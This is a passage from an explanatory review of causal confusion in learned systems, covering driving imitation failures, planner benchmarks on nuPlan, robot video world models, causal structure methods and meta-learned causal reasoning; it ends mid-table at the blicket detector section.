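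*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) reports this failure in CARLA, a driving simulator. The network received a camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed. In the training data, a stationary car nearly always remained stationary in the next frame, so the network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and some of the cars it drove stopped and never restarted.

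More data made this worse. The researchers trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by an automated expert, and with more hours, a larger share of trips failed because the car stood still. Training on 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. Most of the additional hours showed the same ordinary behaviour, which strengthened the correlation. The network also reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were common in the training data, although colour has no bearing on whether to brake.

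As a partial fix, Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to use visual evidence such as free road and traffic lights. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

Wen and colleagues looked for the same habit in six simulated robots. They hid the robots' velocities but gave the imitator the last two observations, which were enough to work out the velocities. In all six tasks, previous actions predicted the next action better for the imitator than for the expert. One walking robot fell because it never bent its right knee, and some copies of another never started moving.

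Removing the earlier observation would not have solved the problem, because the imitator did better with two observations than with one in five of the six tasks. Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network to predict the previous action from the imitator's internal activity, and penalised the imitator whenever the prediction was good. The second network was also given the correct next action, so the imitator could keep any information that the previous and next actions shared and lost only the other information about the previous action.

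The full method raised the walking robot's average reward from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. It made little progress on a humanoid robot, and Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet with image input, the case that matters most for driving.

Prediction accuracy can be a misleading measure of performance. In their Hopper experiments, a version of the corrected imitator predicted the expert's next action with about ten times the error of the ordinary imitator but earned more than twice the reward.

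### Deleting road users who don't matter

Driving systems can also wrongly rely on road users who have no influence on the driver. In *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Google and Waymo, the driverless-car company, tested for this in networks that forecast a car's path. Five people watched each 20-second recording and marked every road user who might have influenced the car making the recording. The researchers counted a road user as relevant if even one of the five had marked them, and on average only 13% were relevant. They then deleted the other road users and ran the forecasts again.

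Each network predicts six possible paths. The error is the average distance in metres between the car's true path and the closest of the six. Since the deleted road users had not affected the driver, the correct path stayed the same.

| Network | Original error | Average change in error, up or down | Change relative to original error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.141 m | 37.5% |
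| SceneTransformer | 0.250 m | 0.067 m | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.101 m | 25.7% |
| MultiPath++, trained on all road users | 0.900 m | 0.226 m | 25.1% |
| SceneTransformer, trained on all road users | 0.305 m | 0.081 m | 26.6% |
| SceneTransformer, predicting all paths jointly | 0.493 m | 0.170 m | 34.5% |

Most forecasts barely changed after the deletions, but some errors changed by more than a metre and a few by as much as eight. In one scene, the network stopped predicting the right turn that the car actually made. For MultiPath++, 43% of forecasts improved, so its average error rose by only 5%, and an ordinary accuracy score would not have shown most of the effect.

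Roelofs and colleagues suggest several explanations. A network may infer where the road is from parked cars instead of using the map, since some forecasts broke the map's rules after the deletions. It may have memorised irrelevant details of the training scenes. Or it may handle empty streets badly because it has seen few of them.

The last explanation probably accounts for part of the result. When the researchers deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change in error across networks fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 metres, nearly three times as much, so the networks distinguish between the two groups to some extent. The labels are also imperfect, because the instructions did not ask people to trace indirect influences, such as a car at the front of a queue.

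Randomly removing stationary road users during training reduced one network's average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and made its ordinary forecasts more accurate. Even so, Roelofs and colleagues conclude that such networks may not be reliable enough without additional parts that do not learn.

### Matching the driver and driving well

All these results depend on the difference between open-loop and closed-loop tests. An open-loop test compares a system's output with a recorded drive, which the output cannot change. In a closed-loop test, the system controls the car, so its actions change what it sees next. If the car drifts slightly to one side, the system has to continue from a position that no human driver put the car in.

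*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds, and the other cars either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car being tested. The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and combines measures such as progress and comfort, but a serious failure such as an at-fault collision usually reduces it to zero.

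One of the planners was the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule more than twenty years old for following the car ahead:

acceleration = a × (1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the safe gap. The constants a and δ set how strongly the car accelerates. On an open road the last term is close to zero, so the car speeds up towards v₀. If the gap shrinks to s*, the last term reaches 1 and a moving car brakes.

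| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, reacting traffic | Closed-loop, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 | 59 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 | 93 |

PDM-Open, a small network that Dauner and colleagues built for comparison, matched human drivers most closely, which gave it the highest open-loop score, but it was among the worst at driving. Its only inputs were the route and the car's own motion, so it had no information about other road users. When it drove, its small errors accumulated until, in one example, the car left the road. In the same scenario, a rule-based planner drove safely, but its open-loop score fell because it took a different lane from the human driver.

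PDM-Closed, which the researchers also designed, is a simple explicit planner. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates each for four seconds, and picks the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. It assumes that every other road user will keep moving at its current velocity.

The researchers then added a network that corrected PDM-Closed's path to resemble a human's. When it corrected only the part more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car never used, the open-loop score rose from 42 to 84 and the driving stayed the same. When it corrected the whole path, the open-loop score rose further to 87, but the closed-loop score in reacting traffic fell from 92 to 58.

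This comparison gave rule-based planners some advantages. PDM-Closed's scoring closely resembles the benchmark's own, and all the planners received a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users. The reacting cars also follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) acknowledges that this may favour planners built on the same model.

### Have learned planners caught up?

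By 2026, learned planners had nearly caught up on nuPlan's ordinary scenarios, but most of the best published scores came from systems that combine learning with rules. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) collects the scores below and adds a new rule-based planner. The first number in each cell is for replayed traffic and the second is for reacting traffic.

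| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenarios | Hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 / 92.1 | 65.1 / 75.2 |
| Look's lattice planner | Rules | 90.0 / 90.4 | 75.3 / 79.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 / 82.8 | 76.0 / 69.2 |
| CaRL | Learned | 91.3 / 90.6 | not reported |
| PLUTO | Learned and rules | 92.9 / 89.7 | 80.1 / 76.9 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned and rules | 94.3 / 92.9 | 78.9 / 82.0 |

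CaRL, which scores within 1.5 points of PDM-Closed, was trained by reinforcement learning, so its training included the consequences of its own actions. The table leaves out GIGAFLOW, which *Mosaic* (2026) describes as the leading learned planner. *MDG* (2025), which introduces another learned planner, also reports that planners with built-in rules score slightly higher.

The hard scenarios make rule-based planners look weaker than they are, because researchers selected them from cases that PDM-Closed handled badly. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a new rule-based planner that scores 80.5 on these scenarios when other traffic reacts to it, mainly because it can change lanes and replan its route, which PDM-Closed cannot do.

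Hand-written rules also work only within a limited domain. According to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), PDM-Closed scores about 92 on ordinary scenarios but about 42 on interPlan, whose scenarios are unusual and highly interactive. Giving it perfect predictions of how other road users would move raised the interPlan score only to 47, so its predictions were not the main problem. Its 15 candidate paths all follow the same lane and may often not have included a good one. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the simple reacting cars with more realistic ones and found that rule-based planners no longer had an advantage.

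### Separating the planner from the rest of the car

Real cars don't receive the exact positions of other road users, so *Look* also tested planners in HUGSIM, a simulator that generates realistic camera images. UniAD, a learned driving system, detected the surrounding objects in every run, and only the planner changed. Nine of 16 textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's own learned planner, which scored 32.0 out of 100. The best textbook planner scored 41.8.

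UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, while the best textbook planner, using the same detections, did so in 13. Across all scenarios, UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. The textbook planner completed the route in 31 of those 182 cases, so in at least those 31, the perception was good enough and the learned planner caused the collision. This result doesn't extend to every learned planner, because a newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

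A driverless taxi fleet's crash rate is harder to interpret because it depends on the sensors, maps, hand-written checks and human assistance as well as the planner, and on the streets and weather the company chooses to drive in. A low rate can be good evidence that the service is safe where it operates. But the planner might still rely on a wrong cue that rarely fails on those streets, or whose errors other parts of the system correct. Records of how often the checks or human assistants overrode the planner, and why, would be better evidence of what it has learned.

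## Robots and video world models, with and without built-in causal structure

PDM-Closed can drive well in ordinary traffic while assuming that every other car keeps its current velocity. A robot arm reaching for a cup can't rely on a similar assumption, because the cup moves only if something touches it, and how it moves depends on the grip. Several research groups therefore train robots' transition models on video. These models learn to predict how the whole scene will change, whereas MuZero's model has to predict only rewards, values and moves.

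### Planning towards a picture

Zhu distinguishes between models that predict future images and models that predict a more compact representation of the scene, called latent-space models. Meta's V-JEPA 2 is a latent-space model. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained its encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the representation of the hidden parts. The videos did not include a record of actions, so the network could not yet predict how a robot's actions would change the scene.

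The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of people operating a Franka robot arm by remote control. The second network takes the current picture, the gripper's position and an action, and predicts the representation of the picture a quarter of a second later.

The user sets the robot's task by supplying a picture of the desired result. The robot then repeats this loop:

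1. It encodes the current camera picture and the goal picture.
2. It draws 800 candidate actions at random and predicts the representation that would follow each one.
3. It scores each candidate by the distance between the predicted representation and the goal's, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers.
4. It draws new candidates from around the best ones and repeats this ten times.
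5. It carries out the chosen action, takes a new picture and plans again.

For example, if the goal is 10 cm to the left and the best early candidates are moves of 12 cm and 7 cm to the left, the next round will draw candidates from around 9.5 cm. The same method can search over sequences of several actions, but the robot then carries out only the first before replanning. The distance to the goal picture takes the place of a learned value function.

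Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that do not appear in the robot data. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained by imitation on more than a million robot recordings and then on the full dataset of Franka recordings. Each figure averages 20 trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
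| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move a held box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The planner did well for a robot in a new room, but it had extra help with picking up and placing objects. The researchers supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and switched between them on a fixed schedule. The success rates are also rough, since the planner succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, even though the longer task includes a grasp.

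In one laboratory, the researchers also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video. The robot reached its target position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. Choosing each action took four minutes, even with a tenth as many candidates, so the comparison reflects the time needed to generate video as well as the quality of the predictions.

### What goes wrong in the robot's predictions

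V-JEPA 2-AC is sensitive to camera position. The model must infer from the image which way is "left" for the arm, often with the robot's base out of view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked for all their experiments. In one reaching task, the move the model rated best was in the right direction but only about half as long as it should have been. Replanning after every action can correct this kind of error, but it cannot help much if the model consistently gets the direction wrong.

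The model could also learn what follows successful movements without learning when a command will fail, because the training data record movements that happened. An action in the data is the change in the gripper's position between two pictures, but in use it is a command. If a heavy object blocks the arm, the recorded movement would be close to zero, while the planner's command might still be 10 cm.

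*RoboWM-Bench* (2026) identified a related error in models that generate video. It converted generated videos of manipulation into robot movements and carried them out. In some videos the gripper appeared to reach its target, but the arm was distorted, and the real joints ended up somewhere else. Success fell as tasks grew longer. Fine-tuning one model on 50 recordings per task improved its performance.

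Better predictions of what actions do can improve planning even if nothing else changes. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) used a video model to predict the result of each candidate action and a separate network to estimate which result was most likely to succeed. With the candidates and the success estimator held fixed, training the video model to match the effects of actions more closely raised success on a long task, opening a bin and throwing away two items, by 8.4 percentage points on average.

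### Larger models and longer tasks

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) scaled up the V-JEPA approach in *RoboJEPA*, training models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot. On a real Franka arm, they gave the planner one picture of the final result and no intermediate pictures.

| System | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
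| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π₀-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | 5% | 0% | 53% |

π₀-FAST and π₀.₅ are vision-language-action models, which turn pictures and a written instruction directly into movements. They had different training and a different kind of goal, so the table doesn't show which approach is better. RoboJEPA's 27% is not comparable with V-JEPA 2-AC's higher rates either, because V-JEPA 2-AC had the intermediate pictures.

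In simulated tasks, models could move the arm to a position after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, avoid an obstacle after between 10²¹ and 10²², and push an object towards a target after about 10²². In the pushing task, the arm starts and ends in the same pose, so only the object's position differs between the starting and goal pictures. The planner can succeed only if its model predicts that contact moves the object. This is good evidence that the larger models predict some effects of contact, although the researchers counted any movement towards the target as a success.

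Prediction error also fell steadily with training compute C, following this curve:

error = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the error that would remain however much compute the researchers added. They fitted the curve to models with up to 2 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the errors of the larger ones. It also suggested that the models were already near E for this data and training method, so more compute alone would have brought limited gains. Training them to predict ten steps ahead instead of two lowered E and made planning around an obstacle much more reliable.

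The search can fail even when the transition model is good enough. To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the gripper must first move towards the object, which may make the picture less like the goal. A planner that looks only a short way ahead will reject this move. *PILOT* (2026) compared planners on a real robot, using the same world model and looking the same distance ahead. The plain planner completed none of its trials, but a version that also imagined intermediate pictures completed 55%. Starting the search from a learned policy's suggestions also cut the planning time needed for the best results on one task from about 32 seconds to 10. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a two-level planner given one goal picture picked up and placed a cup in 70% of trials and a box in 60%. V-JEPA 2-AC's ordinary planner failed at these tasks without intermediate pictures.

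### Familiar, recombined and out-of-range physics

Researchers can rarely tell from real robot data whether a model has learned a physical law or remembered similar scenes. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested this by training video models on simulated balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell along a curve. The simulator followed exact equations, so they could measure whether a generated ball moved correctly.

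The models predicted motion almost perfectly when speeds and sizes were within the training range. They also improved on new combinations of familiar objects as training covered more combinations. But they failed when speeds or sizes were outside that range, and training larger models on more data did not solve the problem.

Judging by their errors, the models seemed to be copying the most similar training examples. Colour counted most towards similarity, followed by size, speed and shape. If each colour had always appeared with one shape in training, a model could change an object's shape to the one paired with its colour. A planner using such a model might do well with familiar objects but mispredict a faster ball or an object with a new colour.

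### Robots in altered scenes

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Many vision-language-action models succeed in more than 90% of its standard tests. Two benchmarks published in 2025 use altered versions of these tests to measure how much of that success depends on details of the training scenes.

*LIBERO-PRO* changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models that had scored above 90% fell to 0% in its generalised setting. Some still made the same grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object. *LIBERO-Plus* made seven kinds of milder changes, including to the lighting, the camera angle and the arm's starting position. Changing the camera angle or the arm's starting position cut success from about 95% to below 30%.

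Changing the instruction had little effect on the models' performance in *LIBERO-Plus*, and further tests suggested that this was because the models largely ignored the instructions. If the scene is usually enough to identify the task, a policy can score highly by recognising the scene and repeating a memorised movement.

The wording of an instruction can also cause real robots to fail. In tests by Zholus and colleagues, π₀.₅ succeeded in 53% of trials when told to pick up and place an object but in none when told to lift one, although picking something up involves lifting it. The researchers suspect that the word "lift" was too rare in its training data.

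The policies in the LIBERO tests choose movements directly, without comparing possible futures, so the results show weaknesses in policies rather than in world models. A planner like V-JEPA 2-AC might cope better with a moved object because it compares its predictions with a goal image. However, its sensitivity to camera position suggests that planning would not protect it from every change in these benchmarks.

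### Schema Networks and altered Breakout

One possible remedy is to build causal structure into the model. Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious introduced an early example, Schema Networks, in 2017. The system learned small rules about objects in Breakout, such as what happens to a ball that touches a wall. The same rule applied wherever the objects were, and the planner worked backwards from a reward to find actions that would produce it.

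After the agents had trained on the ordinary game, the researchers moved the paddle, added a wall in the middle or changed which bricks gave rewards. Schema Networks kept playing well in several of these versions without retraining. A3C, a reinforcement learning method that trains a policy without a transition model, did much worse, even when the paddle was only slightly higher.

The rules were reusable because each one depended only on nearby objects, so if the paddle moves, the ball still bounces off it the same way. But the system received the objects and their properties as input, so the test left out the difficult problem of finding them in pictures. The new versions also mostly rearranged familiar objects and did not change how a bounce works.

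### A distribution over causal graphs

Robots often have sensors that measure quantities such as position and speed, which makes it easier to represent causes as separate variables. In *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning*, Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025) built a transition model called CADY that uses such variables. Its graph records which current variables and actions influence each variable at the next step. For example, a wheeled robot's heading depends directly on its turning command but not on its forward speed.

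The researchers built in the rule that influences run only from the present to the next step. CADY learned the rest:

1. They trained a network that used every input to predict every output.
2. They measured how strongly each output depended on each input and converted the results into probabilities between 2% and 98%.
3. They trained a second network that drew a new graph from these probabilities for every prediction and used only the inputs that the graph allowed.

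Sampling many graphs helps because more than one may fit the data. Using one fixed graph instead lowered performance by 3.2% on a pole-balancing task and 5.8% on a robot-arm pushing task.

However, the method can inherit confounding. Step 2 measures what the first network relies on, and a network trained on barometers and storms would rely on the needle. Murillo-González and colleagues acknowledge that their measure was not designed as a test of causation, and they call the model "causally-informed". The learned graph for pole-balancing mostly matched the true one but gave too little weight to one real influence.

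Their main baseline was PETS, a group of larger networks that use every input. When one sensor froze during a trial, CADY's performance fell by 1.6 percentage points less than PETS's in pole-balancing and 6.1 points less in pushing. The researchers also simulated a wheeled robot on rough ground and added noise to its position estimates. The table gives the share of successful trips.

| Variance of the noise | Easier route, CADY | Easier route, PETS | Steep route, CADY | Steep route, PETS |
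|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 45% | 68% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 75% | 28% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 93% | 5% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 40% | 3% | 15% |

CADY did better than PETS in most conditions, but it already had much of that lead without noise. On the easier route, PETS improved as the noise rose to 0.2, which suggests that it was a poor fit for the task even without noise. On the steep route, CADY lost its advantage under strong noise. These results support CADY as a model for this robot more clearly than they support the claim that causal structure protects against noise.

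In another test, the researchers secretly changed how strongly the robot responded to its commands, as a slippery surface might. CADY's prediction errors stayed lower than the baselines' before and after retraining on recent data. Its error rose by 0.010 when turning changed and by 0.016 when forward speed changed. Murillo-González and colleagues attribute the difference between these two increases to CADY's ability to ignore irrelevant variables. But turning affects only the heading, while forward speed affects both position coordinates, so a perfect model of the old robot would show the same pattern. The test also measured only one-step predictions, not whether the robot completed its tasks.

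### A causal module for latent models

Camera images don't come divided into separate variables, so Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) tried to learn them in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*. They added a module to eight existing latent world models. The module converts the world model's internal state into variables joined by a learned causal graph, then converts them back before the transition model makes its prediction. During training, it can also use the simulator's true state to give the variables a physical meaning.

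To test the models, the researchers changed something in a simulated scene, such as an object's position, and ran the simulator to get the correct outcome. Each model then had to pick that outcome from a set of candidates. In a simulation of three bodies attracting each other by gravity, the module raised one model's accuracy from 11% to 41%.

The gains were uneven elsewhere. In a chemistry simulation, accuracy rose by 9 to 14 percentage points for several models but fell from 53% to 36% for one. The module also made some ordinary predictions worse. In the same simulation, another model's accuracy at predicting ten steps ahead fell from 78% to 25%.

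An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, gives more reason for caution. In the gravity simulation, the full system scored 31.0%, compared with 11.5% for one baseline, but it still scored 27.7% without the causal module. About five-sixths of the improvement therefore came from other changes, probably including the longer training process. Ding and colleagues did not test planning, so it is unclear whether the module would lead to better decisions.

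### Treating a shift as something to infer

CADY keeps the same distribution over graphs after training, even if the robot's recent experience suggests that something has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) describes a planner that would work out, while acting, what had changed. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. The paper's version has a separate transition rule for each variable, and a shift is an intervention that changes one or more of these rules.

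The planner keeps a probability for every combination of state and shift, and updates it after each observation. Suppose a delivery rover doesn't know whether the ground is dry or icy and starts with a probability of 50% for each. Its wheels slip on 10% of steps on dry ground and 60% on ice. If they slip on the first step, the probability of ice rises to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 86%

If they don't slip on the first two steps, it falls to

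0.4² / (0.4² + 0.9²) = 16%

The rover can use this probability to choose a route. Suppose a steep route is worth 10 points on dry ground and −20 on ice, and a longer route is worth 4 points on either. If p is the probability of ice, the steep route is worth 10 − 30p on average, so it is better only when p is below 20%. After two steps without a slip, the rover should take the steep route.

The best available value in this example is the larger of 10 − 30p and 4, so its graph consists of two straight line segments that meet at p = 20%. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the graph is made of straight or flat pieces for any number of states and steps. Standard POMDP algorithms rely on this form, so they can also plan under an unknown shift.

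The proof assumes that the causal graph is correct and that the planner has a list of possible shifts. Some shifts also can't be told apart. For example, if a fair coin starts landing heads 75% of the time, half the tails may have become heads, or all the tails may have become heads while half the heads became tails. Ceriscioli and Mohan report no experiments, so their work shows that this kind of planning is possible in principle, but not that it makes a robot more reliable.

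### How fast a causal model adapts

If a shift changes only one mechanism, a causal model should need to relearn only that mechanism. Bengio and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that the correct causal model would therefore adapt faster than any alternative. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on the simplest case, with one cause and one effect.

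The barometer can serve as an example, with air pressure as the cause and the needle as the effect. Each has K possible levels. Two models can fit the same records equally well:

Causal model: P(Pressure) × P(Needle | Pressure)

Anticausal model: P(Needle) × P(Pressure | Needle)

If the barometer moves to a place with lower average pressure, the needle still responds to pressure in the same way, so the causal model has to update only P(Pressure), which has K numbers. The anticausal model has to update both of its parts, which have K + K² numbers in total. With K = 20 levels, the causal model updates 20 numbers and the anticausal model updates 420.

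Le Priol and colleagues measured how far each model's parameters had to move, because counting parameters doesn't prove that learning will be faster. They proved that when the cause changes, the squared distance is at least K times greater for the anticausal model. This distance dominates a standard upper bound on the error after a given number of training examples. In experiments with 20 levels, the causal model adapted faster, but its advantage was small when most of the probability fell on a few outcomes.

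The conjecture fails for some changes to the effect. If somebody starts setting the needle at random, so that it no longer depends on pressure, the causal model has to change its needle prediction for every pressure level. In one set of experiments, the anticausal model adapted faster to this kind of change, even though it had the direction of causation wrong. The causal model was still faster on average over equal numbers of changes to the cause and the effect. In another set of experiments, neither model had a consistent advantage in adapting to this kind of change.

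Le Priol and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover many of the changes that matter to robots. They studied changes that completely cut the link between cause and effect, but a slippery floor alters the effect of a command without removing it. Their result also concerns how quickly a model can learn from new data, not how well it performs before it has any.

### Varied data or a built-in graph?

Models trained on broader data can learn to separate causes from correlations without an explicit graph. Moving a few coins during training had this effect in CoinRun, as did training the taxi networks on random routes. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, compared the two approaches in simulated tasks that require several agents to coordinate, for example by giving way to one another.

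As with driving logs, recordings of expert agents may leave out the reasons for their actions. Ghosh therefore replaced some of the experts' actions with random ones:

action probability = (1 − σ) × expert's choice + σ × random choice

If σ is 0, the data contain only expert behaviour. Raising σ weakens the link between the actions and the experts' hidden reasons, as random assignment does in a drug trial.

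Across 1,240 trained models, causal graphs and predictions both became more accurate as σ, the randomness in the data, increased. Models with more accurate graphs therefore also made better predictions, but this association disappeared when Ghosh compared models with the same σ. The randomness was a confounder, and the better graphs did not cause the better predictions. A model without a graph predicted as well as one with a graph when both had the same data.

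A graph did help when the agents could see only part of the scene and when the layout went beyond those in training. It can supply information that the data lack, but only if it is correct. Ghosh found that a corrupted graph was worse than no graph. Any method that estimates its graph from a network trained on confounded data runs this risk.

Random actions are easy to collect in a simulator, but on a real robot they can break things, and most of them never touch an object. People who operate robots to collect training data tend to move purposefully, so a model may learn little about unusual actions from thousands of extra hours of recordings. Deliberately varying speed, grip and camera position would probably be more useful. Where such variation is too expensive or dangerous to collect, building in well-tested causal knowledge, such as which motor drives which joint, could help more than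 adding recordings of successful work.

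## Agents that must discover causes by acting

Most of the systems discussed so far could do well in testing without discovering any new causes, because the rules were the same as in training. Researchers have also built tests in which the causes differ from task to task, so an agent must find out what causes what, usually by running its own experiments, before it can choose well.

### A new causal graph in every episode

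Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, trained a recurrent network on small random causal graphs. Each graph has five variables, and each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus a little noise:

Xᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢXⱼ + noise

Each weight is −1, 0 or 1, where 0 means no link. With ten possible links, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 graphs. The agent never sees one of the variables, which has no causes of its own and can confound the other four.

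An episode lasts five steps. The first four are the information phase, in which the agent picks one of the four visible variables at each step and sees the values of all four variables. The last step is the quiz, in which the environment sets one visible variable to −5 and tells the agent which. The agent then picks a variable and receives its value as the reward.

The researchers compared three versions of the task:

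- *Observation.* When the agent picks a variable, it sees a case in which that variable happened to equal 5.
- *Intervention.* When the agent picks a variable, the environment sets it to 5, which cuts it off from its usual causes.
- *Counterfactual.* The agent intervenes as before, but the quiz asks what would have happened in the previous step if the environment had set a different variable to −5. The noise stays the same as in that step.

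After training, the researchers froze the network's weights and tested it on 408 graphs. Neither these graphs nor versions of them with relabelled variables had appeared in training. The network therefore had to learn about each test graph during the episode and hold what it learned in its memory.

Suppose A raises B and lowers C, and the quiz sets B to −5. In ordinary data, a low B goes with a low A and therefore a high C, so an agent that relied on correlations would expect C to be high. But setting B doesn't change A, so C stays near zero. The agent may therefore overlook a variable that B actually raises.

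The best agent in the observation version earned significantly more than any strategy could earn from correlations alone, a limit calculated from each graph's true joint distribution. Its advantage came only from quizzes in which the chosen variable had causes of its own. When a variable has no causes, setting it tells you the same thing about the other variables as observing it, so correlations give the right answer.

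Observations generally can't reveal the direction of causation, but the links in these graphs only ever ran from earlier variables in the list to later ones. The agent could learn that order in training and then use it to interpret correlations in new graphs.

Intervening improved the overall reward only slightly, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). It clearly helped when the variable in the quiz shared a hidden cause with another variable, a case where observation alone should be insufficient. The counterfactual agent earned still more, but only when several variables tied for the highest expected value. For example, if C and D are both expected to be near zero, but C was 0.15 higher in the previous step than its causes predicted, the agent should choose C.

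### Which shortcuts the test excludes

Choosing at random earns −1.25 on average, and merely avoiding the variable set to −5 earns about 0. Two simpler agents without memory earned roughly these amounts. The trained agents could not have memorised the answers because the test graphs were new, and the comparison with the best correlational strategy rules out pure association as an explanation. Agents that picked variables at random in the information phase did worse than those that chose for themselves, so the trained agents had also learned which tests were useful.

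In the intervention version, an agent could still answer the quiz without representing a graph. It could set each visible variable to 5 once, recall what happened when it set the one named in the quiz, and pick whichever variable fell furthest. This works because the effects are linear, so setting a variable to −5 moves the others in the opposite direction from setting it to 5. The agent would be using real causal effects without a graph, much as the gas grill agent could know what the knob does without representing the flame. The observation result is harder to explain this way, because that agent has no interventions to recall.

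### Learning from other people's experiments

Dasgupta and colleagues' intervention agents could experiment throughout training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn to experiment just by imitating records of an expert's experiments.

Judea Pearl has argued that a system fitted only to observed data stays at association, the lowest of his three levels of causal reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues reply that passive data need not be observational. A record of someone else's intervention still describes an intervention, just as experimental data do not become observational when someone reads them in a paper.

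Their formal argument considers demonstrations in which an expert first tries every variable and then pursues a goal:

do(X₁ = x₁), do(X₂ = x₂), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), then the best action for the goal

The first part is a fixed routine, so an agent that copies it can carry it out on a graph it has never seen. The agent's memory then contains the results it needs to work out the new graph. In principle, the agent could also learn from many examples how to turn such results into a good action.

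The experiment used five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph in every episode. In the training demonstrations, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E, and the agent still earned close to the highest possible reward.

They also compared the agent's choices with four simpler rules. One repeated whichever action had produced the highest value of the goal variable. Another picked the variable that had changed the goal most and reversed its direction if necessary, which is close to the shortcut in Dasgupta and colleagues' intervention test. The other two used correlations. The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more closely than they matched any of these rules.

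In another test with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to experiment only on those five, including in combinations it had never seen.

Written explanations helped with harder tasks. In one task, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and only one of these properties determined which object earned a reward. Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, was given four worked examples, and the property that mattered in each was always one of the same two. It could then run experiments and choose correctly when the third property mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

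Explanations could even help agents separate causes that the actions and rewards did not. When the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, agents trained to predict explanations about shape went on to choose by shape.

These results show that passive data can support causal learning, but they depend on several conditions. The data must include interventions and their results. The agent must also be able to intervene when it meets a new problem, since watching the new system was not enough in a follow-up experiment. The experts' decisions also followed from results that the imitator could see, which is often not true of hospital records and driving logs. A treatment planner also could not safely try every drug on a new patient to find out what it does.

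The experiments also used small graphs without feedback loops and a practically unlimited supply of near-perfect demonstrations. Lampinen and colleagues expect agents that act during training to develop more robust strategies than those that only imitate.

### Which objects switch on the machine?

The psychologists Gopnik and Sobel introduced the blicket detector in 2000 to study children. It is a machine that switches on when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Any one blicket is enough under a disjunctive rule, while a conjunctive rule requires all of them at once.

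With four objects, there are 16 possible sets of blickets and two rules, which makes 32 explanations. Suppose objects 1 and 2 are the blickets, and someone tests each object alone.

| Test | If either blicket suffices | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|
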